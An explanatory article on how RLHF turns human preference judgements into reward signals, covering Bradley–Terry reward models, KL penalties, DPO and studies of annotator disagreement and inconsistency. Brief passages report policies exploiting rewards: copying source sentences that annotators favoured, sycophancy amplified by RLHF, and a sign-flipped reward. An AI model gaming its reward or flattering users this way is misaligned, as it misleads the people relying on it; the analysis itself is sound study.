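# Why the reward used to train a language model differs from what people said they preferred

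## How does a human judgement become a training reward, and where can the two part?

Pretraining on a huge body of writing teaches a large language model to predict text, but this alone does not make it answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses the model has produced, a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a numerical score, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly.

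Annotators are the people who judge responses, whether they are paid contractors or ordinary users. Their deliberate judgements, such as a choice between two responses, a rating or a thumbs-up, are called explicit feedback. Training maximises the reward signal, a number that no annotator gave. It is computed from annotators' judgements in several steps, and it can contradict those judgements.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method on simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used it to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following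 version of GPT-3.

### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma" and nothing else. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

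Call the prompt x, the preferred response A and the other one B. The recorded choice is a single bit. It does not reveal whether the person cared about the right name, the full sentence or the advice to check. From many such bits the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

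$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and its input here is the reward margin, A's score minus B's. A margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to the score of every response changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the responses their contractors had written averaged 0.

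Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here y_w is the response the annotator chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and the expectation is an average over all recorded comparisons. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one. It adds about 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points below, and more if it scores lower still.

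Suppose ten annotators judge the same pair and seven prefer A, so the vote share (the fraction who prefer A) is 0.7. For this pair alone, the loss is smallest when the margin is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because σ(margin) is then 0.7 and matches the vote share exactly.

Real datasets rarely record how several people voted on the same pair of responses. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to a prompt at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, but to save money they had only one contractor label most comparisons. Most pairs therefore have no vote share, and the reward model's estimate of how other people would have split is based on similarities it has learned between that prompt and others.

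### From a score to a trained model

The language model in training is the policy, written π. Before this stage the developer keeps a copy of it, the reference policy π_ref, which has usually already learned from human-written examples. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

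The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. The divergence is zero when the policy has not changed and grows as the policy drifts. The weight λ, written β in many papers, sets how strongly drift is penalized.

The penalty is there because a reward model is only trustworthy on text resembling what annotators judged. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy produced strings of repeated words. With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a simple form:

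$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

If the reference policy produces A and B from the seven-to-three pair equally often, the optimal policy with λ = 1 produces them in the ratio 70 to 30, the same as the vote. With λ = 0.1, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used λ = 0.001 and thought that the penalty might be unnecessary. Actual training runs stop well before the theoretical optimum, so the formula shows which way the ratio moves but doesn't predict its final value.

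*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges this formula to express the reward as λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels out of the margin between any two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself, so the developer can aim at the same optimum by training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

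### What counts as a gap

The gap is a difference between what identified people said about a response and how the reward ranks or weighs it.

The simpler way for the reward to differ from people's preferences is in ranking, as when most of a group prefers A to B but the reward gives B the higher score. The clearest case on record was caused by a bug. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to favour positive, happy continuations of a story and to give sexually explicit ones very low ratings. The labels were fine, but a change to the code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write what annotators had rated worst while the text stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

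The reward can rank response A first, as people did, and still overstate or understate how much better they thought it was. Bai and colleagues let annotators say how strongly they preferred a response, discarded the weakest preferences, and counted the rest equally. The margin between two responses' rewards, when fitted to such data, reflects how many people preferred A but hardly reflects how much they cared. If 95 people in 100 slightly prefer tidier formatting, the vote implies a margin of 2.9, while a 60–40 split over whether medical advice is dangerous implies a margin of only 0.4.

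Reward and preference can also differ when whole classes of response are compared rather than single pairs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that annotators can prefer responses that agree with the user in nearly every comparison while such responses still get a lower average reward. Suppose every disagreeing response scores 0, while seven in ten agreeing responses score 1.5 and the other three score −4. A randomly drawn agreeing response then beats a disagreeing one 58% of the time, yet agreeing responses average −0.15 because the few very low scores outweigh the many moderately high ones. The margin in each pair is the one the annotators' choices imply, so the conflict appears only in the averages.

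The word "identified" in the definition also matters, because one score per response cannot match two annotators who disagree. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted about 72% of the choices made by the contractors whose judgements trained them, and two of those contractors agreed with each other about as often. The 28% error rate on individual choices is therefore weak evidence that the reward had departed from the group's preferences. Most of the prompts came from users who were not among the contractors, so the reward could match the contractors' preferences and still miss what the users wanted. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports a related mismatch in public preference datasets, where an independent reward model sometimes scored the rejected response above the chosen one. This is a useful warning sign but not a gap as defined here, because the scores came from an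 outside model and, in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had supplied the judgements.

A separate problem arises when annotators' judgements differ from what the researchers wanted. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The researchers had wanted real summaries, but annotators preferred the copied ones to human-written summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, perhaps because copying is quick to check and rarely introduces errors. The reward matched the annotators' preferences, so the fault lay in the judgements or in the instructions behind them, and correcting how the reward was calculated would not have fixed it. Bai and colleagues likewise noticed that their annotators often preferred responses containing web links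 that did not work.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the pipeline: that a person has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They question the first two, which concern whether people's answers reflect real preferences. Whether the reward matches those answers is a mostly separate question. The two questions overlap in one case, when a person would answer differently next week, because the reward can match only one of the two answers.

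### Where the signal can change

Between the annotator's screen and the finished policy there are six places where this can happen.

- The form of the question limits what an answer can express: a forced choice, a scale with a tie in the middle and a thumbs-up each record something different, as Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, illustrates with real interfaces.
- The same annotator may answer differently on another day: in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who came back after three days preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons.
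- Pooling replaces many people with one rate of preference for each pair, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes as the plain average of the annotators' individual probabilities, and the loss then works as a voting rule that few developers chose deliberately.
- The reward model computes its score from a compressed internal representation of the prompt and response, so it cannot reproduce every pattern of choices that people might make.
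- Developers add terms that no annotator supplied, such as the fixed score of −1 that Ziegler and colleagues gave to continuations with no full stop in the required place.
- Strong optimisation magnifies small errors, because even a slight difference between two scores can then shift a large amount of the policy's probability, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out.

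### Why disagreement first counted as noise

The early papers mostly treated conflicting answers as imperfect readings of one shared judgement. This was a natural assumption for Christiano and colleagues, who wrote of a single human overseer and mostly used tasks with a true score, such as points in an Atari game, against which they could check the result. For the purposes of the experiment, a contractor who preferred the lower-scoring clip had usually made a mistake. Their model allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however large the difference between the clips.

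Text has no game score, so Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used their own opinion instead. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they defined their task as producing summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They trained the annotators to agree with them and kept checking that the annotators did. By the end, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Under this definition, an annotator who disagrees with the researchers is wrong, and averaging such errors away is good practice.

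Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this role "extension": annotators extend the designers' own judgement. He contrasts it with two other roles, in which annotators provide independent evidence about some fact or represent the public and have some authority over what the system does. The distinction matters when annotators disagree, because a majority vote loses nothing by discarding the answer of a stand-in who misread the instructions, but if the annotator is a representative, it overrules the people he or she represents.

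Researchers raised doubts in the same papers that established the method. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their questions had no unambiguous right answer, since an annotator often had to weigh one summary's inaccuracy against another's omissions. They put the word "noise" in quotation marks and warned that averaging more labels would not remove all the difficulties. Bai and colleagues instead largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, relying on the variety of the data and the "wisdom of the crowd". That makes it harder to call a dissenting answer a mistake, though the loss still treated it the same way. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group whose members' views should count for more.

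The noise assumption is a fair approximation for some comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it holds when annotators understand the question in the same way, have stable views, and can express them through the interface, and they think that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet those conditions. The question about South Africa's president probably meets them, but a request for advice on whether to end a pregnancy probably does not. The Bradley–Terry loss does not distinguish the two cases, so seven votes against three produce the same margin of 0.85 in both.

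## How often do annotators disagree with one another, and why?

A few preference datasets record how several people judged the same two responses. Annotators often disagree, though how often depends a good deal on what researchers ask and how they count disagreements.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. If a share v of people prefer A, two people drawn at random both choose A with probability v² and both choose B with probability (1−v)², so they agree with probability

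$$v^2 + (1-v)^2$$

If people split seven to three over a pair of responses, two randomly chosen annotators will agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. An even split gives 50% agreement, the same as random guessing, so 58% is only 8 percentage points above chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *PaperArena* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that read scientific papers, gives the usual formula:

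$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If A and B each win about half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

Kappa can mislead when one label dominates. If two annotators each answer "acceptable" nine times in ten, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar pattern among scientists who judged 908 items from reviews of research papers. On two yes-or-no questions where one answer dominated, their agreement was almost perfect by another chance-corrected measure, but kappa was much lower.

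When annotators answer on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Weighted and plain kappas are not comparable, and most of the values below for large preference datasets are weighted.

### The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy

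Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict individual choices. A model that gives one answer per pair does best by choosing the response most annotators prefer, so when they split seven to three, it can match a randomly drawn annotator at most 70% of the time. Two randomly drawn annotators agree only 58% of the time, because each sometimes prefers the minority response.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had produced none of that data agreed 77.3% of the time. If agreement is about 73% and every pair of responses splits people in the same proportion, with a share v preferring the more popular response, then v² + (1−v)² = 0.73, which gives v = 0.84. A perfect predictor, which always picks the more popular response, would therefore match 84% of individual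 answers.

In practice, some pairs divide people more than others. Suppose that everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and that people split evenly on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73%, but the best possible predictor now scores only 73% too, because it can't beat chance on the evenly split pairs. For any other mixture with the same agreement, the best possible score falls between these two extremes. InstructGPT's reward models, which matched about 72% of choices, may therefore have been anywhere from almost at the limit to about 12 points below it.

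Researchers sometimes treat human agreement as the limit on a model's accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts on each pair. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.428). The paper calls this a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and concludes from its own model's 65.7% accuracy that the remaining error comes largely from ambiguous pairs.

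Agreement of 71.4% among experts does not necessarily limit a model to 71.4% accuracy, because the ceiling against a single expert could be as high as 83%. Lv and colleagues also scored their model against the majority vote of the three experts, which is easier to predict than one person's answer, and that ceiling could be as high as 92%. The true limit might still be 71.4%, but only if the experts all agreed on some pairs and were evenly split on the rest.

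We cannot tell which case holds from three votes per pair. The rate of agreement and the share of unanimous pairs depend only on the average of v(1−v), so every mixture with the same rate of agreement has the same share of unanimous pairs. A fourth judgement helps, and one is available from early summarisation work, in which Stiennon and colleagues compared their annotators' labels with researchers' own. One annotator matched a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators did so 77% of the time.

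If annotators and researchers had the same spread of opinion, agreement would rise from 72% to 78% if all pairs were equally divisive, but would not rise if everyone agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. The observed result is close to the first prediction, which puts the ceiling for those summaries in the low eighties. This result comes from a subset of one dataset, and the rates have errors of a few points, so it is at best a hint about other datasets.

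### Two datasets with several votes per pair

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed study of disagreement in general-purpose preference data. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose publishers had released only pooled labels. Most of the prompts in both datasets came from real users.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators from a pool of 189 judged each pair, and could call either response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs in the version with all annotations restored. Three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000 rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned the difference between the two responses' ratings into a preference, slight for one point and significant for two or more.

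"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge and the weighted kappa is 0.268. In HelpSteer2, 24% diverge and the weighted kappa is 0.389. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

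The gap between 39% and 24% arises partly because four people have more chances to disagree than three. On pairs that divide the public 84 to 16, three annotators will not all agree 40% of the time, and four will not all agree 50% of the time. The lower kappa in MultiPref does suggest weaker agreement, but strong opposition is more common in HelpSteer2, and the two groups of annotators answered different questions, so it is hard to say which group was more divided.

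### How published agreement gets so high

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement between annotators on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified their guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings out of as many as five. It reached 0.791 after they dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings still differed widely. In total, the team and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations.

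Annotators also disagreed when they compared two responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The raw judgements had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and removing pairs where even those differed by more than two points, raised it to 0.843. In one of the paper's examples, a pair with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 is removed because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, still differ by 4. Also removing the pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, raised kappa to 0.878.

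Some of this is reasonable, since clearer instructions can remove real confusion and some annotators do work carelessly. But selecting the closest answers raises agreement whatever the annotators were doing. When five people choose between two responses, at least three must choose the same one, so keeping the three closest votes would give perfect agreement even if all five people had tossed coins. A finer scale and smaller teams weaken this effect but don't remove it. The kappa of 0.878 describes only the judgements that were kept, so 0.489 is the better guide to how far people agreed.

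### Experts, and narrower questions

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and people with software engineering experience for code. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general prompts, which had no such requirement. All three values were calculated after the same kind of filtering, so they can't show much about whether expertise raises or lowers agreement.

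Agreement figures without that filtering are lower. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, experts compared documents and other products from their own occupations, spending more than an hour on the average comparison. They agreed 71% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors. The experts in Lv and colleagues' study agreed more on law (kappa 0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). The researchers deliberately made these comparisons hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

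Agreement falls further when the subject is personal. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three annotators choosing the better response in emotional conversations agreed 57.6% of the time on average, with kappa ranging from −0.02 to 0.23 across pairs of annotators. With only three annotators, one unusual person can shift these numbers a lot. At the high end for open preferences, people comparing 300 pairs for *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, approached 80% agreement even with ties allowed.

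Much higher agreement appears when researchers replace "which is better?" with a narrower question:

- In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs under a protocol with four set dimensions. Kappa between any two of them was 0.67 to 0.77, and all three gave the same label to 70 of the pairs.
- In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three raters marked work against specific pass-or-fail criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time.

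These studies used different people and material, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that much disagreement comes from what a question leaves open. Narrowing the question doesn't remove this source of disagreement, because someone still has to choose the criteria and how to weight them. Two people can agree that a report is accurate but too long and still disagree about whether to prefer it to another.

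### Why annotators disagree

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read diverging pairs from both datasets and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair can belong to several categories, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Apparent cause | What annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear request | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
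| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
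| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Examples of disagreement are often mundane. Someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Someone else told the model to pretend to be a database server, and the two responses followed different but sensible readings of the request. In one, the model introduced itself as a server and described its qualities. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited.

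Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear request, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This is the best direct evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but it relies on a small amount of hand coding. The researchers built the categories from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each to test whether they applied the categories consistently. Their kappa for the full set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so they fairly often assigned different causes to the same disagreement. The estimates are also subject to sampling error, since a share of 38% in a random sample of 100 could easily be 29% or 47% in the full dataset.

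It is also hard to infer the cause of a disagreement from the text of the responses. Two responses may differ in length without that being why annotators disagreed about them. The researchers coded only diverging pairs, so we can't tell whether differences in length are more common there than among pairs on which everyone agreed. The categories also overlap, so a pair that involves verbosity may also involve a factual error. The 75% is better read as the share of disagreements in which taste or ambiguity plausibly played a part.

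The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Disagreements about refusals are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a collection Anthropic built to test harmlessness, and rare in HelpSteer2.

Some disagreement comes from annotators' errors, and treating that part as noise is reasonable. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so an annotator who overlooks a mistake will often prefer the wrong response. The summarisation researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which is another reason not to attribute all disagreement to taste. Some of the increase may be deference, but when people share an aim, as these researchers did, discussion can also reveal an oversight or a different reading of the task. It helps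 much less when two users simply want answers of different lengths.

### When more than one response is acceptable

A forced choice can also produce disagreement between people who would have been happy with either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice in *Hidden Consensus*. They collected prompts on contested issues in Malaysia, such as language policy, religion and working life, and had three language models answer each one. Three participants then marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. After filtering, the study had 20 participants, 107 prompts and 963 ratings, of which 625 were "acceptable".

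On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were each accepted by two or more raters. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a consensus that different responses can be valid within different cultural or practical frames, which choosing a single winner would hide. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

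The 79% needs a baseline, however. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. Imagine that every rating were an independent toss of a coin that lands on "acceptable" 65% of the time, with no shared view of any response. A given response would win at least two of its three votes with probability

$$3(0.65)^2(0.35) + (0.65)^3 \approx 0.72$$

Applying the same formula to three responses with a 0.72 chance each gives about 80% of prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses. The coin reproduces most of the study's other numbers too:

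| | Observed | Independent ratings at 65% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses | 79% | 80% |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted responses | 21% | 18% |
| Cases where one person accepted all three responses | 26% | 27% |
| Cases where one person accepted exactly two | 44% | 44% |
| Cases where one person accepted exactly one | 28% | 24% |
| Cases where one person accepted none | 2% | 4% |

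Chua and colleagues considered whether some participants were accepting responses indiscriminately. They found no correlation between how many responses a person accepted and how often those responses had majority support (r = −0.09). But there would also be no correlation if participants' ratings were independent of one another. A response that one person has accepted needs only one of the other two votes for a majority, and it would get one 88% of the time regardless of how many responses the first person accepted.

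Participants who disagreed could each have had good reasons that the others did not share, and their written explanations suggest that many did. On a prompt about a village proverb, all three raters accepted a piece of practical advice, and two also accepted a response that read the proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. But the counts alone are not evidence that people agree on a set of valid answers. Evidence of such agreement would require acceptances to cluster on particular responses more than chance predicts.

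The 20 participants accepted nearly two of the three responses on average, and each of them averaged more than one. For 44 of the 107 prompts, there was no single most-accepted response. The exact acceptance rate will not carry over to ordinary preference data, because there were so few participants and the prompts were chosen for being contentious. But if the same people had faced a forced choice, they would often have had to reject a response they found acceptable, and the data would not have distinguished it from one they thought was bad.

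## Does one person's answer record a stable preference?

People also change their answers when asked again. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with only 46 and 29 comparisons, the difference could be chance. Someone who picks the same favourite 80% of the time would repeat an answer 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Participants may be a little more consistent than this suggests, because they could also answer "about the same", and switching to a tie counted as a failure to repeat the choice.

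Other kinds of judgement are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first, while two random ratings would be that close only about half the time. But judging similarity is a different task from choosing which response you prefer.

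### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have studied unstable answers for sixty years, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply three of their ideas to RLHF.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave essentially random answers. People with no opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results shift a good deal when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

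A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. People react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although both describe the same fact. They may also choose A over B when comparing them directly, then give B the higher score when asked to rate them.

People can also attach different meanings to the same word, which survey methodologists call measurement non-invariance. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, though each may have a stable preference.

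When annotators with no opinion answer at random, the reward understates the preference of those who have one. Suppose 90% of people with an opinion prefer response A to response B, but 40% of annotators have no opinion and toss a coin. A's vote share falls from 0.90 to 0.74 and its Bradley–Terry margin from 2.2 to 1.0, though the reward still ranks A first. Wording that sways most people in the same direction can change which response wins, and collecting more answers to the same wording won't correct the error. If annotators understand "helpful" differently, the vote averages answers to different questions.

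### Four consistency checks

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking annotators by asking for the same judgement under different conditions.

| What changes | What an inconsistent answer suggests | What the check cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time: the same item comes back later | The person has no real opinion | Whether the opinion was absent or built on the spot |
| Wording: the same request in other words | The person built the preference from surface details | Whether the two wordings really mean the same |
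| Order: the same two responses, swapped | The person answered carelessly or anchored on one response | Whether the two responses were simply close in quality |
| Related items: different questions about one value | The person has no settled position on that value | Whether the questions really concern the same value |

Answers within about 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale count as the same. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can pass all four checks, so researchers need interviews or comparisons between groups to find differences in how people interpret a word.

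Repeating 5% of items to check annotators' consistency adds about 5% to the cost of annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. But with 20 repeats, someone whose true consistency is 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%, so a check of this size identifies only the least reliable annotators.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with language models and rated responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 user prompts, without any model responses, from 0 to 100.

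Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One person in PRISM gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. One person in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, then 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

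Both percentages probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, and a person might reasonably give different scores to the two responses in each of the other 71. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. The 240 includes about 106 observations that moved in the expected direction by more than 15 points.

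Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. Each opening prompt in PRISM drew up to four responses, which gives up to 48,000 same-prompt pairs. If the larger pool includes those pairs, the 56% mostly reflects people giving different scores to different answers.

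The better evidence comes from the three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning. In 47 of 281 observations (17%), an annotator's ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24% for the reactor prompts, but the average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so annotators may have agreed that one request was worse. For two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, the averages were 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, which is hard to explain as a reasonable response to the prompts.

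### What kind of inconsistency is it?

To explain the PRISM inconsistencies, the researchers sorted by hand the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical.

| Class | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The "Hello" exchange | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
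| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classes also depend heavily on the coders' view of the content. The coders called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible reason to have a preference, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that class. Only four cases concerned contested values, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most.

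Some of the 44 cases may not be changes over time. Kirk and colleagues describe no planned retest, but after the opening turn their interface showed two responses from the same model, which could have been identical. Several of the cases are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." The person may have seen two copies of the same reply and set the sliders differently because the task seemed to require a winner.

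### Would removing inconsistent annotators change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator a and theme t

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

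A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive.

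But the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, and Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to plainly harmful. An annotator who distinguishes mild from severe requests within a theme therefore looks less consistent than one who rates them all as severe.

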